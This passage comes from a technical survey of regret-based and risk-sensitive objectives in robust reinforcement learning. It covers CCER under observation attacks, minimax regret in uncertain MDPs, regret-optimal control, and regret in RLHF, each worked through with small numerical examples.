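The within-condition part of the variance does not contain $d$. If returns have a standard deviation of 30 in both conditions, this part adds 900 to each policy's variance, for totals of 1,476 and about 920. Removing the rest of Careful's regret would lower its total by only 20. A policy with no regret but a standard deviation of 40 would have a variance of 1,600, higher than either of theirs, and minimax same-policy regret would still rank it first.

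Regret is not a reliable measure of the between-condition part of the variance either. For Fast, that part peaks at 1,600 when half of all trips are attacked. It falls to zero when every trip is attacked, because there is only one condition, even though the policy loses 80 points each time. The average loss, $pd$, keeps growing with $p$, so it is a better reason to reduce regret than variance is.

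### Two counterexamples

The algorithms of Belaire and colleagues minimise CCER in place of exact regret. For an action $a$ at observation $z$, CCER charges a penalty of

$$R(z,a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,a),$$

which is the reward the action would earn if the observation were true, minus the lowest reward it could earn in the neighbourhood. CCER is the discounted sum of these penalties over a run, averaged over the random transitions. That average hides any gamble in the transitions.

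Suppose the car can take a mountain pass or a toll road. Snow closes the pass half the time. The toll road's later reward is certain, but its immediate reward depends slightly on the true state. Later rewards do not depend on what the car observes, and rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Reward now, as observed | Reward now, at worst | Later reward | Mean return, undisturbed | Variance, undisturbed | CCER |
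|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain pass | 1 | 1 | 100 or 0, equally likely | 51 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Toll road | 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 51 | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that minimises CCER takes the pass. Exact same-policy regret gives the same ranking if the chance of snow is equal in all neighbouring states, because an attack then does not change that chance.

In the other counterexample, rewards do vary across the neighbourhood. One action earns 1 in the observed state, 0.9 at worst and 5 at best. Its rewards span 4.1, and their variance is about 3.6 if those three values are equally likely, but its CCER penalty is only 0.1. An alternative that earns 1 in the observed state and always between 0.8 and 1 has a penalty of 0.2. CCER therefore treats the alternative as riskier, although its rewards span a range about twenty times smaller. The variant of CARRL that penalises the gap between an action's highest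 and lowest possible values would treat the first action as riskier.

The penalty also depends on which state the agent observes. If the three states with rewards of 0.9, 1 and 5 all lie in one another's neighbourhoods, the penalty is 0 when the agent observes the worst state and 4.1 when it observes the best. CCER measures how far an observation may overstate the reward of an action. This is sensible for robustness because a reward higher than expected does no harm.

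The original claim is close to correct if "high variance" means a large possible shortfall. When rewards are spread symmetrically around the observed one, the shortfall is half the range, so shortfall and range rank actions identically. Belaire and colleagues' driving example also fits this meaning, because the car leaves enough room around other vehicles to allow for errors in its distance readings.

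The wording matters more in the design of one of the paper's algorithms, which aims to maximise value in "low-variance" neighbourhoods and minimise regret in "high-variance" ones, using CCER to tell them apart. The mountain pass would count as low-variance, so the algorithm would add no caution there.

### Penalising variance and tails directly

A designer who wants to limit the effect of chance can penalise variance in the objective. Maximising the mean-variance objective $\mathbb{E}[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$ leads to the toll road for any positive weight $k$, however small.

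Subtracting $k$ times the variance from the mean can also rank a free gain below nothing. With $k = 1$, a coin toss that pays 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, less than a certain 0. Variance is therefore not a "coherent" risk measure, since one requirement of coherence is that an option that is never worse than another must not score lower (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). It is also awkward to optimise, because the gradient-based learning methods for it converge slowly, reach only local optima and need huge samples (*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

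Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a coherent risk measure. For returns, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean at $\lambda = 1$ and approaches the worst possible return as $\lambda$ shrinks. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mountain pass scores 1 and the toll road scores 51.

CVaR and same-policy regret are closely related when chance plays no part within either condition. Suppose Fast always returns 100 undisturbed and 20 under attack, and one trip in ten comes under attack. Half of the worst fifth of trips are then attacked trips, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}$ is 60. For any $\lambda$ of at least $p$,

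$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(G) = V^\pi - \frac{p}{\lambda}\big(V^\pi - V^{\pi,\mu}\big),$$

which is value minus a caution weight of $p/\lambda$ times regret. The two objectives separate once chance enters. The worst fifth of trips then includes undisturbed trips that went badly through bad luck, and CVaR penalises those as well.

This relation holds only if the data include attacked trips. On undisturbed trips alone, Fast's return in this example is always 100, so its variance is zero and its CVaR is 100 at every level. Neither measure reflects the 80 points Fast would lose under attack.

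### When risk aversion amounts to robustness

Some risk measures provide robustness against an adversary that changes the environment's dynamics rather than the observations. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of a total cost equals the expected cost under the worst changes to the transition probabilities within a budget $\eta$. The adversary multiplies each transition probability by some factor, and the product of these factors along any trajectory may not exceed $\eta$. The corresponding CVaR is the average cost over the worst $1/\eta$ of outcomes. With a budget of 8, for example, the adversary could double the probability of a bad transition three times in one run. It could then raise another probability only if it had lowered one earlier in that run.

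Grand-Clément places this result in a general theory. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and judges a policy by its worst case over that set. Every coherent risk measure can be written as a worst-case expectation over a set of probability distributions, but the shape of the set depends on how the designer applies the measure.

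- Applied once to the return of the whole run, it leads to an uncertainty set in which the changes allowed at one step depend on those made at others. The probabilities may also depend on the entire history. Such problems are typically hard to solve.
- Applied afresh at every step, it leads to a "rectangular" set, where the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Standard step-by-step methods then work. However, the score can depend on when rewards arrive as well as on the distribution of their total, and Chow and colleagues consider this version very conservative because the worst can happen at each step.

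Grand-Clément derives these equivalences for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best policy, which tracks a running risk level alongside the state, turned out to be flawed, but the equivalence for a fixed policy still holds. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a small example in which the algorithm estimates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0, and so selects one of them. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value function of a policy that uses the running risk level and that policy's actual CVaR.

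A designer can also protect against both bad luck within a model and errors in the model itself. Ni and Lai (2024) do this in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* by optimising CVaR under the worst transition model in a set.

None of these equivalences covers an observation adversary. Chow and colleagues' adversary only multiplies probabilities, so an event with zero probability stays at zero. An observation attack can make the car swerve where the undisturbed policy never would, and so may produce a trajectory that never occurs in normal driving. A good CVaR in normal conditions therefore gives no guarantee against misreported states.

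### Risk sensitivity added to adversarial training

Aversion to chance may still help against observation attacks in practice. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, train agents on an exponential utility, which for small $\beta$ behaves like a mean-variance objective:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + o(\beta).$$

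Here $\beta$ is a risk parameter, not the caution weight, and a negative value makes the agent risk-averse. With $\beta = -0.01$, the mountain pass scores about 39.0 when calculated exactly and 38.5 when calculated from the first two terms. The toll road scores 51.

They then calculate a certified lower bound on performance that holds against any attack within a total budget for the episode. The policy they certify adds Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. Risk-averse training generally gave a higher bound than ordinary training, particularly for larger attack budgets. This was true even when the bound was on the plain average return. Past a certain point, more risk aversion made the policies too cautious and the bound fell.

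A plausible explanation is that states where bad luck causes large losses are often states where a misreading does too, as when a car follows closely at speed. The mathematics does not require this overlap, and the deterministic version of Fast has none. A higher certificate is weaker evidence than a higher return under attack, because the calculation may give a tighter bound for some policies than for others.

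"Risk" has a different role in RACER, a method from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. A learned adversary disturbs a simulated robot during training, and an unrestricted one tends to keep knocking the robot into fallen positions from which it learns little. RACER defines a risk score $R(s)$ that rises when, for example, the torso drops below a set height, and gives the adversary the reward

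$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big),$$

where $r_p$ is the robot's own reward. The adversary now loses reward while the robot is in a risky position, so it eases off there. On a walking and running task, this produced higher returns than an adversary without the risk term, while an adversary that attacked harder in risky positions did worse.

The results also varied less across five training runs with different random seeds, but that variation reflects how reliably training works. RACER's second penalty, on the squared difference between two learned estimates of the same action value, reduces disagreement between the estimators. Neither part of the method penalises the variance of the trained robot's return.

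### Variance between training scenes

Reference regret reduces yet another variance. Proposition C.9 of Nie and colleagues concerns how much it varies from one traffic scene to another. Write $J_s(\pi)$ for a planner's expected return in scene $s$ under a given type of attack, and $\Delta_s = J_s(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_s(\pi)$ for its regret. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_s[\Delta_s] = \mathrm{Var}_s[J_s(\pi)] + \mathrm{Var}_s[J_s(\pi_{\text{ref}})] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(J_s(\pi), J_s(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

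Regret has no more variance than raw return when twice the covariance between the two planners' returns is at least the variance of the reference's return. If both planners' returns have a standard deviation of 30 across scenes, this requires a correlation of at least 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 180 for regret, compared with 900 for raw return. At 0.3, the variance of regret is 1,260, so a poorly matched reference makes the signal noisier.

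Nie and colleagues have reason to expect a high correlation between the two planners' returns, because training starts from the reference planner and a penalty keeps the new planner close to it. A crowded junction lowers both returns, and any part of a scene's difficulty that affects both equally cancels when one return is subtracted from the other.

The subtraction changes the numbers used in training but not what happens to the car. $J_s$ is already an average over chance events within the scene, so the proposition does not address the variance those events cause.

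Nie and colleagues use the result to justify applying CVaR to regret instead of raw return, so that hard scenes do not dominate training. Their implementation supports a narrower version of this argument, because it applies CVaR within each scene to two attacks, one by a single hostile vehicle and one by a pair. Difficulty shared by both attacks cannot change which is worse, so the reference used to compute regret matters only when one attack is inherently harder than the other.

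When one attack is harder than the other, subtracting the reference can shift training weight to the easier one, as it did with the scenes in the earlier example. In their experiments, removing CVaR lowered the score on a hard set of test scenes from 80.05 to 77.40. That comparison measures the value of CVaR's tail weighting but doesn't show how much the subtraction contributes.

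## Minimax regret when dynamics or rewards are uncertain

Researchers used regret to make planning robust before anyone applied it to observation attacks. In this older work, the agent sees the true state but lacks an exact model of its actions' effects. Researchers estimate transition probabilities and costs from limited data, and the true values may differ from case to case, as when two patients respond differently to the same drug. Regret here is measured against the best policy for the true model (best-policy regret).

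### Several candidate models

An uncertain Markov decision process (uncertain MDP) is a set of MDPs that share their states and actions but may differ in transition probabilities, in rewards or in both. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, use a finite list of sampled models, in each of which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Let $V_q(s,\pi)$ be the expected total cost from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ in model $q$, and let $\pi^*_q$ be the best policy for that model. The objective is

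$$\min_\pi \max_q \big[V_q(s_0,\pi) - V_q(s_0,\pi^*_q)\big].$$

The standard robust MDP objective, $\min_\pi \max_q V_q(s_0,\pi)$, is maximin stated for costs and does not subtract the optimal cost under each model. A single model in which every policy has a high cost can therefore determine which policy is chosen. Regret includes only the part of that cost that a better policy would have avoided.

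Rigter and colleagues trace minimax regret in this setting to Xu and Mannor's *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) and to work by Regan and Boutilier from the same year, both of which cover only uncertain costs or rewards. They also credit Xu and Mannor with noting that the best policy may have to randomise to hedge between models.

### Why the worst case does not split into steps

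Suppose a driver has a two-leg trip, with roadworks on the main road on exactly one leg. The main road has no delay when clear and a 10-minute delay with roadworks. A side road adds 4 minutes on either leg. The driver can instead commit at the start to a motorway, which adds 10 minutes over the whole trip. A driver who knew where the roadworks were would take the side road on that leg only, for a total delay of 4 minutes.

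| Route | Delay, works on leg 1 | Delay, works on leg 2 | Maximum regret | Sum of each step's worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, main | 10 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Side, side | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Main, side | 14 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Side, main | 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Motorway | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Taking the side road on both legs is the right choice, with a maximum regret of 4 minutes. The last column is the sum of the worst-case regrets for each leg, calculated separately. Taking the side road on either leg wastes 4 minutes only if the roadworks are on the other leg. These two losses cannot both occur on one trip, but the sum of 8 counts both, so a planner who used it would choose the motorway.

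The coupling also makes memory useful. A driver who takes the main road on leg 1 learns where the roadworks are and can then take the side road on leg 2 only if needed. The regret is then 6 if the roadworks are on leg 1 and zero if they are on leg 2.

### The regret Bellman equation

For a single known model, regret does split into steps. Rigter and colleagues write $\bar C(s,a)$ for the expected immediate cost of an action and define its gap as

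$$Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a) = \bar C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s',\pi^*) - V(s,\pi^*).$$

This is the extra cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. The regret of a policy then satisfies

$$\text{reg}(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[Q^{\text{gap}}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\text{reg}(s',\pi)\Big],$$

with zero regret at the goal. When the equation is unrolled over a whole run, the optimal values of the intermediate states cancel and only $V(s_0,\pi) - V(s_0,\pi^*)$ remains.

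With several models, the algorithm chooses at each state the action that minimises the worst bracketed term over all models. This amounts to playing against an adversary who may switch models at every step. In the driving example, the adversary could move the roadworks during the trip.

Rigter and colleagues state that the method is exact when uncertainties are independent across states and actions, as in the "rectangular" sets described earlier. They argue that any combination of step-by-step choices is then itself one of the allowed models, so an adversary gains nothing by switching models between steps. This argument works for the robust objective. It is less straightforward for regret, because each gap contains optimal values that depend on costs elsewhere, and the algorithm takes those values from the model chosen for that one step.

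Suppose a zero-cost lane leads from home to a junction, where roads D and E both lead to the goal and each cost 0 or 1. Road B runs directly from home to the goal and costs 0.4 or 1.4. All three costs are independent. Taking the lane and then D has a maximum regret of 1, which occurs when D costs 1 and E costs 0. Road B has a maximum regret of 1.4.

The step-by-step calculation gives taking the lane and then D a regret of 1.6. At the junction it assumes that E costs 0, so choosing D adds 1 to the regret. At home it assumes that D and E both cost 1 and B costs 0.4, so taking the lane adds 0.6. These assumptions about E's cost contradict each other, and the algorithm wrongly selects B. The calculated regret is still an upper bound on the true maximum regret, but independence alone does not make it exact.

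### Planning several steps at a time

For coupled uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by using options, which are plans that run for several steps. The agent commits to a plan for $n$ steps, and the adversary must keep the same model throughout. With $n = 2$, the method finds the right answer in both road examples. As $n$ grows, the game approaches the original problem, and multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the lowest achievable upper bound.

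Each update can take a lot of computation because it requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program's size grows exponentially with $n$, and the solution time can grow exponentially with that size. This exponent does not depend on the total number of states, so problems with many states remain feasible when $n$ is small.

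Rigter and colleagues also bound the overstatement at $n = 1$. If a policy takes at most $H$ steps on average to reach the goal, the overstatement is at most

$$(\delta_C + 2\delta_{V^*} + 2\delta_T C_{\max} H)\,H,$$

where the $\delta$ terms measure how much the models differ in immediate costs, optimal values and transition probabilities, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest expected cost of an action. Step-by-step planning is therefore safest when the models are similar and the runs are short.

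Two of the methods they compared against come from Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues' *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013). Varakantham later worked with Belaire on observation attacks. The first method is a mixed-integer program that finds the best deterministic policy among those that use only the current state. The second, cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR), is an approximation that takes less computation. It adds up the differences between each action's immediate cost and the lowest immediate cost available in that state. In the roadworks example, CEMR gives the motorway a regret of 10 when the works are on leg 2, because the main road is free at first. The true regret is 6, because the works still lie ahead.

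The experiments covered three domains with coupled uncertainties:

- **Medical treatment:** a patient has one of 20 health levels, and a doctor chooses among three treatments over a week. The candidate models represent patients who respond differently.
- **Disaster rescue:** an agent crosses a grid in which the exact positions of swamps and obstacles are unknown.
- **Underwater glider:** a glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day. Twelve hourly forecasts of the currents supply the models.

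Rigter and colleagues scaled each policy's maximum regret so that the worst method on each problem scored 1. In the medical domain, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.91 across methods. The options method generally beat CEMR, robust planning and planning on an average of the models, and improved substantially as $n$ grew. The original one-step CEMR did poorly in all three domains. The 2013 mixed-integer program performed well on smaller problems but found no solution to the medical ones within the 600-second limit. With larger $n$, the options method beat the program even on problems the program could solve in time, because an option can choose different actions at different times in the same state.

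A policy planned on a few sampled models may fail on other models. On 100 fresh medical models, the method that had ranked first on the planning samples fell to second, and its average rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The regret method still performed strongly on fresh models in the medical and rescue domains, but the methods performed more similarly in the glider domain.

### Preparing a small set of policies

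Sometimes the uncertainty disappears just before the agent acts. A rescue team may inspect the site before entering, but have no time to train for a new plan. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, therefore prepare $k$ policies in advance and use the best of them once the true model is known:

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\; \max_{M}\; \min_{i}\, \big[V^*(M) - V(M,\pi_i)\big].$$

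Here $V$ is a reward to maximise, and $M$ ranges over the candidate models. In the roadworks example, the best single route has a regret of 4. Preparing two routes, "side, main" and "main, side", reduces it to zero.

Lutz and colleagues allow only deterministic policies without memory. A policy with memory could work out the true model during the run and change its behavior to match, so what counts as one policy could contain several.

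Even the case $k = 1$ is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. The proof turns a logical formula into an uncertain MDP. Each action sets a variable to true or false, and each model gives a reward only if one particular clause of the formula is satisfied. A policy has zero regret in every model exactly when its choices satisfy the whole formula.

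The KAPS algorithm runs two nested searches. The outer search divides the models into $k$ groups, and the inner one looks for the best shared policy in each group by gradually fixing which actions are allowed. KAPS discards a branch when a lower bound on its regret is at least as high as the regret of a solution already found. It computes this bound for a partially specified policy by completing the policy optimally for each model separately, since no shared policy can do better than these separate completions.

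With $k = 1$ and a limit of five minutes, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 problems. On the other two, its regret was 0.01 higher than the 2013 program's. KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine problems, and the 2013 program did so on three. The table gives maximum regret on four of the problems. "Best individual" computes the optimal policy for each model separately and keeps the one with the lowest maximum regret.

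| Problem | Best individual | CEMR, three-step | Rigter and colleagues, three-step | 2013 program | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disaster Rescue | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster Rescue, large | 1.58 | 3.56 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Taxi | 21.3 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

The comparison puts the options method at a disadvantage because Lutz and colleagues limited every method to policies that cannot vary with time, and Rigter and colleagues had found that time-varying policies were crucial to their results. Still, the simple "best individual" rule beat the three-step method on two of these four problems, so a more elaborate approximation of regret does not guarantee a better policy.

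Adding a second policy brought the largest improvement on every benchmark. It eliminated regret on Frozen Lake and a power-management problem and reduced it substantially on the others. With $k = 2$, KAPS also solved maintenance problems to proven optimality within about 100 seconds, including one with 501 states and one with 100 models. These gains depend on identifying the true model before acting, so they would not carry over directly to an observation adversary, which tries to hide the true state during the run.

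### A controller that knows the future

In the problems above, the comparison policy is chosen with knowledge of the true model but not of random outcomes. In regret-optimal control, a method from control theory, the comparison controller is stronger because it is also chosen with knowledge of every future disturbance, such as each gust of wind that will hit an aircraft. Even the best controller without this advance knowledge therefore usually has some regret.

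A one-step example shows how this works. A controller picks an input $u$ before a disturbance $w$ arrives, and the cost is $(u+w)^2 + u^2$. If it knew $w$, it would choose $-w/2$ and pay $w^2/2$. The regret of any other input is

$$(u+w)^2 + u^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 = 2\big(u + \tfrac{w}{2}\big)^2.$$

If $w$ can range from −1 to 3, the ideal input $u$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The minimax-regret input is the midpoint, −0.5, where the largest regret is 2. Its worst-case cost is 6.5, compared with the lowest possible worst-case cost of 5, at $u = -1$.

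Al Taha and Bitar (2025) study the same trade-off over many steps in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*. The system is linear, $x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t$, and the cost is quadratic in the states and inputs. The baseline is an all-knowing controller whose inputs are a fixed linear function of the disturbance sequence, $K^o w$. Regret is again a squared distance, here between the real controller's inputs and those the all-knowing controller would have chosen.

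Earlier work by Sabag and colleagues (2021) and by Goel and Hassibi (2023) minimised the largest regret over all disturbances up to a certain size. Liu and Seiler (2024) extended this approach to uncertain dynamics. Al Taha and Bitar instead treat the disturbances as random, with an unknown distribution. Their ambiguity set, the distributions they guard against, contains every distribution whose mean is within a squared distance $r_1$ of an estimated mean and whose covariance is within a distance $r_2$ of an estimated covariance, measured in a chosen matrix norm.

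Because regret is quadratic, its expectation depends only on the mean and covariance. The search over an infinite set of distributions therefore reduces to a convex problem for the feedback matrix $K$:

$$\min_K \;\; \mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat\Sigma\, C(K)\big) + r_1\|C(K)\|_\infty + r_2\|C(K)\|_q.$$

The matrix $C(K)$ measures how far $K$ is from the all-knowing controller, and $\hat\Sigma$ is the estimated covariance. The first term is the expected regret if the estimates are right. The second term guards against an error in the mean and equals the worst regret over all disturbances of unit size. The third guards against an error in the covariance and uses the dual of the norm that defines the set.

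The solution depends on the norm used to limit the covariance error. If the largest eigenvalue limits this error and the costs separate across time steps, then as the allowed uncertainty $r_2$ grows, the solution approaches the classical linear-quadratic regulator, a standard non-robust controller designed for uncorrelated disturbances of equal size in every direction. Al Taha and Bitar report that their controllers can outperform earlier distributionally robust ones when little training data is available, but acknowledge that minimising regret can increase the worst-case expected cost.

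### Errors in a learned reward

Researchers have recently begun to use regret in training language models from human feedback. Developers collect people's comparisons between responses, fit a reward model that predicts those preferences, and train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model is only a proxy for response quality, training past some point raises the score while the quality of the responses falls.

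Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the true reward as uncertain. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when rewards follow a distribution $P$. Their objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_{P \in \mathcal U_\delta} \Big[\max_{\beta} J_P(\beta) - J_P(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal U_\delta$ contains the reward distributions within a distance $\delta$ of the learned model. Only average rewards matter, so for each prompt the adversary in effect adds an error to each response's score, and the sizes of these errors may total at most $\delta$.

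For a policy flexible enough to treat every prompt separately, the problem can be solved one prompt at a time. If response $i$ has a proxy reward $\hat r_i$ and a probability $\pi_i$, the worst regret is

$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i.$$

The adversary can do the most damage by using its whole budget to raise the score of one response that already looks good but that the policy rarely gives. The best defence is for the policy to spread some probability over the strongest alternatives.

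Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta$ is 0.5. Ordinary training would always give the first response, and its regret would be 0.3 if the second were really worth 1.3. The regret-optimal policy gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.21. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which maximises worst-case reward, gives each of these two responses half the time. The worst-case reward is 0.50 for ordinary training, 0.59 for the regret-optimal policy and 0.65 for DRO, so in this example the regret-optimal policy protects against the worst case better than ordinary training but less well than DRO.

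Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret-optimal policy earns at least as much true reward as the DRO policy. This supports their claim that regret is less pessimistic, but does not establish a benefit over ordinary training, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top-ranked response is at least as good as either robust policy.

A language model has far too many possible responses to each prompt for the exact formula to be computed. Wang and colleagues instead sample a group of responses and add a bonus to their rewards, replacing the single worst response with a smooth weighting over the group. They also increase $\delta$ as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less reliable farther away. The rest of the training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that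 scores each response against the others in its group.

The experiment used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a separate reward model as the judge. The table gives the highest improvement in the judge's score during training, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
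| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, bonus for one sampled response | 1.17 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

The comparison with DRO is the clearest evidence for using regret, since both methods had the same information about the budget. The evidence for an advantage over ordinary training is weaker. The simpler regret method, which assigns its whole bonus to one sampled response, scored below both GRPO and PPO, so the gain depends on the smoothing and the growing budget as well as the objective. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to calibrate the budget and tune other settings, though never to update the policy. The judge was a learned model, so the scores do not directly measure human preferences.

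### When minimising regret protects less

Kurtz and van Parys (2026) object in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that a regret-optimal decision can give less protection in the worst case than the nominal decision, which is chosen as if the prediction were correct.

For example, in the one-step control problem, the disturbance still lies between −1 and 3, but the controller now has a prediction that it will be 2. The nominal input is then −1, while the minimax-regret input over the whole range is still −0.5.

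| Input | Cost if $w=2$, as predicted | Cost if $w=3$ | Cost if $w=-1$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Regret-optimal, −0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The regret-optimal input has a higher cost than the nominal input both when the prediction is right and in the worst case. It does better at $w = -1$, where a controller that knew the disturbance would have a cost of only 0.5. The nominal input's cost there is 4.5 higher, so minimizing the maximum regret lowers the cost in this easy case and raises it in the hard case, $w = 3$. Even a controller that knew the disturbance would have a cost of 4.5 at $w = 3$, so most of the cost there does not count as regret.

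Kurtz and van Parys find the same pattern when placing a hub to minimise the average squared distance to customers. Regret here is the squared distance between the hub and the customers' true average location, so the regret-optimal hub lies at the centre of the possible averages. If customers can be anywhere, this centre is the predicted average, and minimising regret adds no protection. In their example with a limited set of customer locations, the regret-optimal hub had a higher worst-case average squared distance than the nominal hub at every level of prediction error.

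Minimax regret can behave as the objection describes, but it does not always do so. Among the four driving policies, using minimax regret changed the choice from Fast to Careful and raised the return under attack from 20 to 70. Minimising regret adds protection when the nominal decision's regret is largest in the harmful scenarios, but it can remove some when that regret is largest in the favourable ones.

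Their alternative, globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO), changes the baseline. Let $f(x,p)$ be the cost of decision $x$ when the uncertain parameter is $p$, and let $P_\gamma$ contain the parameters within a distance $\gamma$ of the prediction. Adversarial regret is

$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(x,p) - \min_{x'} \max_{p' \in P_\gamma} f(x',p').$$

The second term is the lowest worst-case cost that anyone could guarantee if they knew how wrong the prediction might be. A missed opportunity in an easy scenario no longer counts unless it also affects the worst case. At a single value of $\gamma$ the second term is constant, so minimising adversarial regret is the same as ordinary robust optimisation. The subtraction matters because GARO considers all error sizes together:

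$$\min_{x,\;\alpha \ge 0}\; \alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x,\gamma) \le \alpha\,\phi(\gamma)\ \text{ for every } \gamma.$$

The designer can set $\phi$ to a constant, which limits the absolute excess cost, or to the best worst-case cost, which limits the excess as a proportion of that cost. In the one-step problem with constant $\phi$, GARO picks an input of about −1.06. For error sizes up to 3, its adversarial regret is at most 0.38, compared with 0.5 for the nominal input and 2 for the regret-optimal input.

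GARO guarantees that no other decision has lower adversarial regret at every error size. It cannot guarantee that $\alpha$ is small, because some problems have no decision that does well at all error sizes.

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on 25 instances of a purchasing problem with 50 items and uncertain prices. On normally distributed data, most versions of GARO balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods. Classical minimax regret either reproduced the nominal decision or did very poorly, but they only approximated it with a finite list of price scenarios because the exact problem is intractable. On data with rare extreme prices, the versions of GARO with the lowest average costs had higher worst-case costs than most alternatives.

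GARO addresses a difficulty that also affects defences against observation attacks, where the designer seldom knows the attacker's true radius. So far it applies only to single decisions in which the uncertainty affects the objective. Kurtz and van Parys leave multi-stage decisions to future work, so there is no version for reinforcement learning yet.

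## CCER and the algorithms that minimise it

Minimax regret is hard to compute for uncertain models because the worst case over a whole run does not split into separate steps. Observation attacks raise the same difficulty. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise CCER, a sum of one-step differences in reward, instead of exact same-policy regret. CCER takes little enough compute to use in training, but it can differ greatly from that regret.

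### Three obstacles to exact regret

Belaire and colleagues' first objection to the exact objective is that there may be infinitely many adversaries, and a defence designed for a few of them may fail against others. This matters less for a fixed policy, because the recursion that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 finds the worst attack without listing the alternatives. However, the worst attack changes with the policy, so training would have to find it again after every update.

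Exact regret also lacks optimal substructure, the property that the best plan from the start contains the best plan from each later point. Q-learning relies on this property because it builds its estimate for one state from the best estimate for the next.

Suppose a car reads a sign at a junction and takes the turning it indicates. The turn earns nothing. The car reaches a fast road if the reading is correct, or a closed road, where no action earns anything, if an attack has altered the reading. On the fast road, driving normally earns 10 in every nearby state, while dawdling earns 0 in the observed state and −1 in the worst nearby state.

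| Plan for the fast road | Largest regret from the fast road | Largest regret from the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 0 | 10 |
| Dawdle | 1 | 1 |

Driving normally has the lower regret when measured from the fast road, but dawdling has the lower regret when measured from the junction, because a car with an expected reward of zero loses nothing when a false sign sends it down the closed road. A learner that worked backwards from the fast road would choose normal driving there and miss the plan with the lowest regret from the junction. Nobody would want that plan, which repeats the idle-policy problem, but the example shows why Q-learning is not guaranteed to minimise exact regret.

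The remaining obstacle is estimating the policy gradient, which PPO uses to adjust its action probabilities. Estimating how the maximum regret changes with the policy is possible, but it would require simulating runs under a huge number of combinations of perturbations. Adversarial training avoids this by fitting a single adversary, which means training a second learner.

### Step regret and its sum

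The penalty that CCER charges at each step is the step regret, the most by which the observation could overstate an action's reward:

$$c(z,a) = \max_{s \in N(z)} \big[R(z,a) - R(s,a)\big].$$

It is never negative, because the observed state belongs to its own neighbourhood. For a policy $\pi$ that takes action $a_t$ at observation $z_t$, Belaire and colleagues' definition of CCER then becomes

$$\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z_t) = c(z_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{\pi}_{\text{CCER}}(z_{t+1})\big], \qquad z_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t).$$

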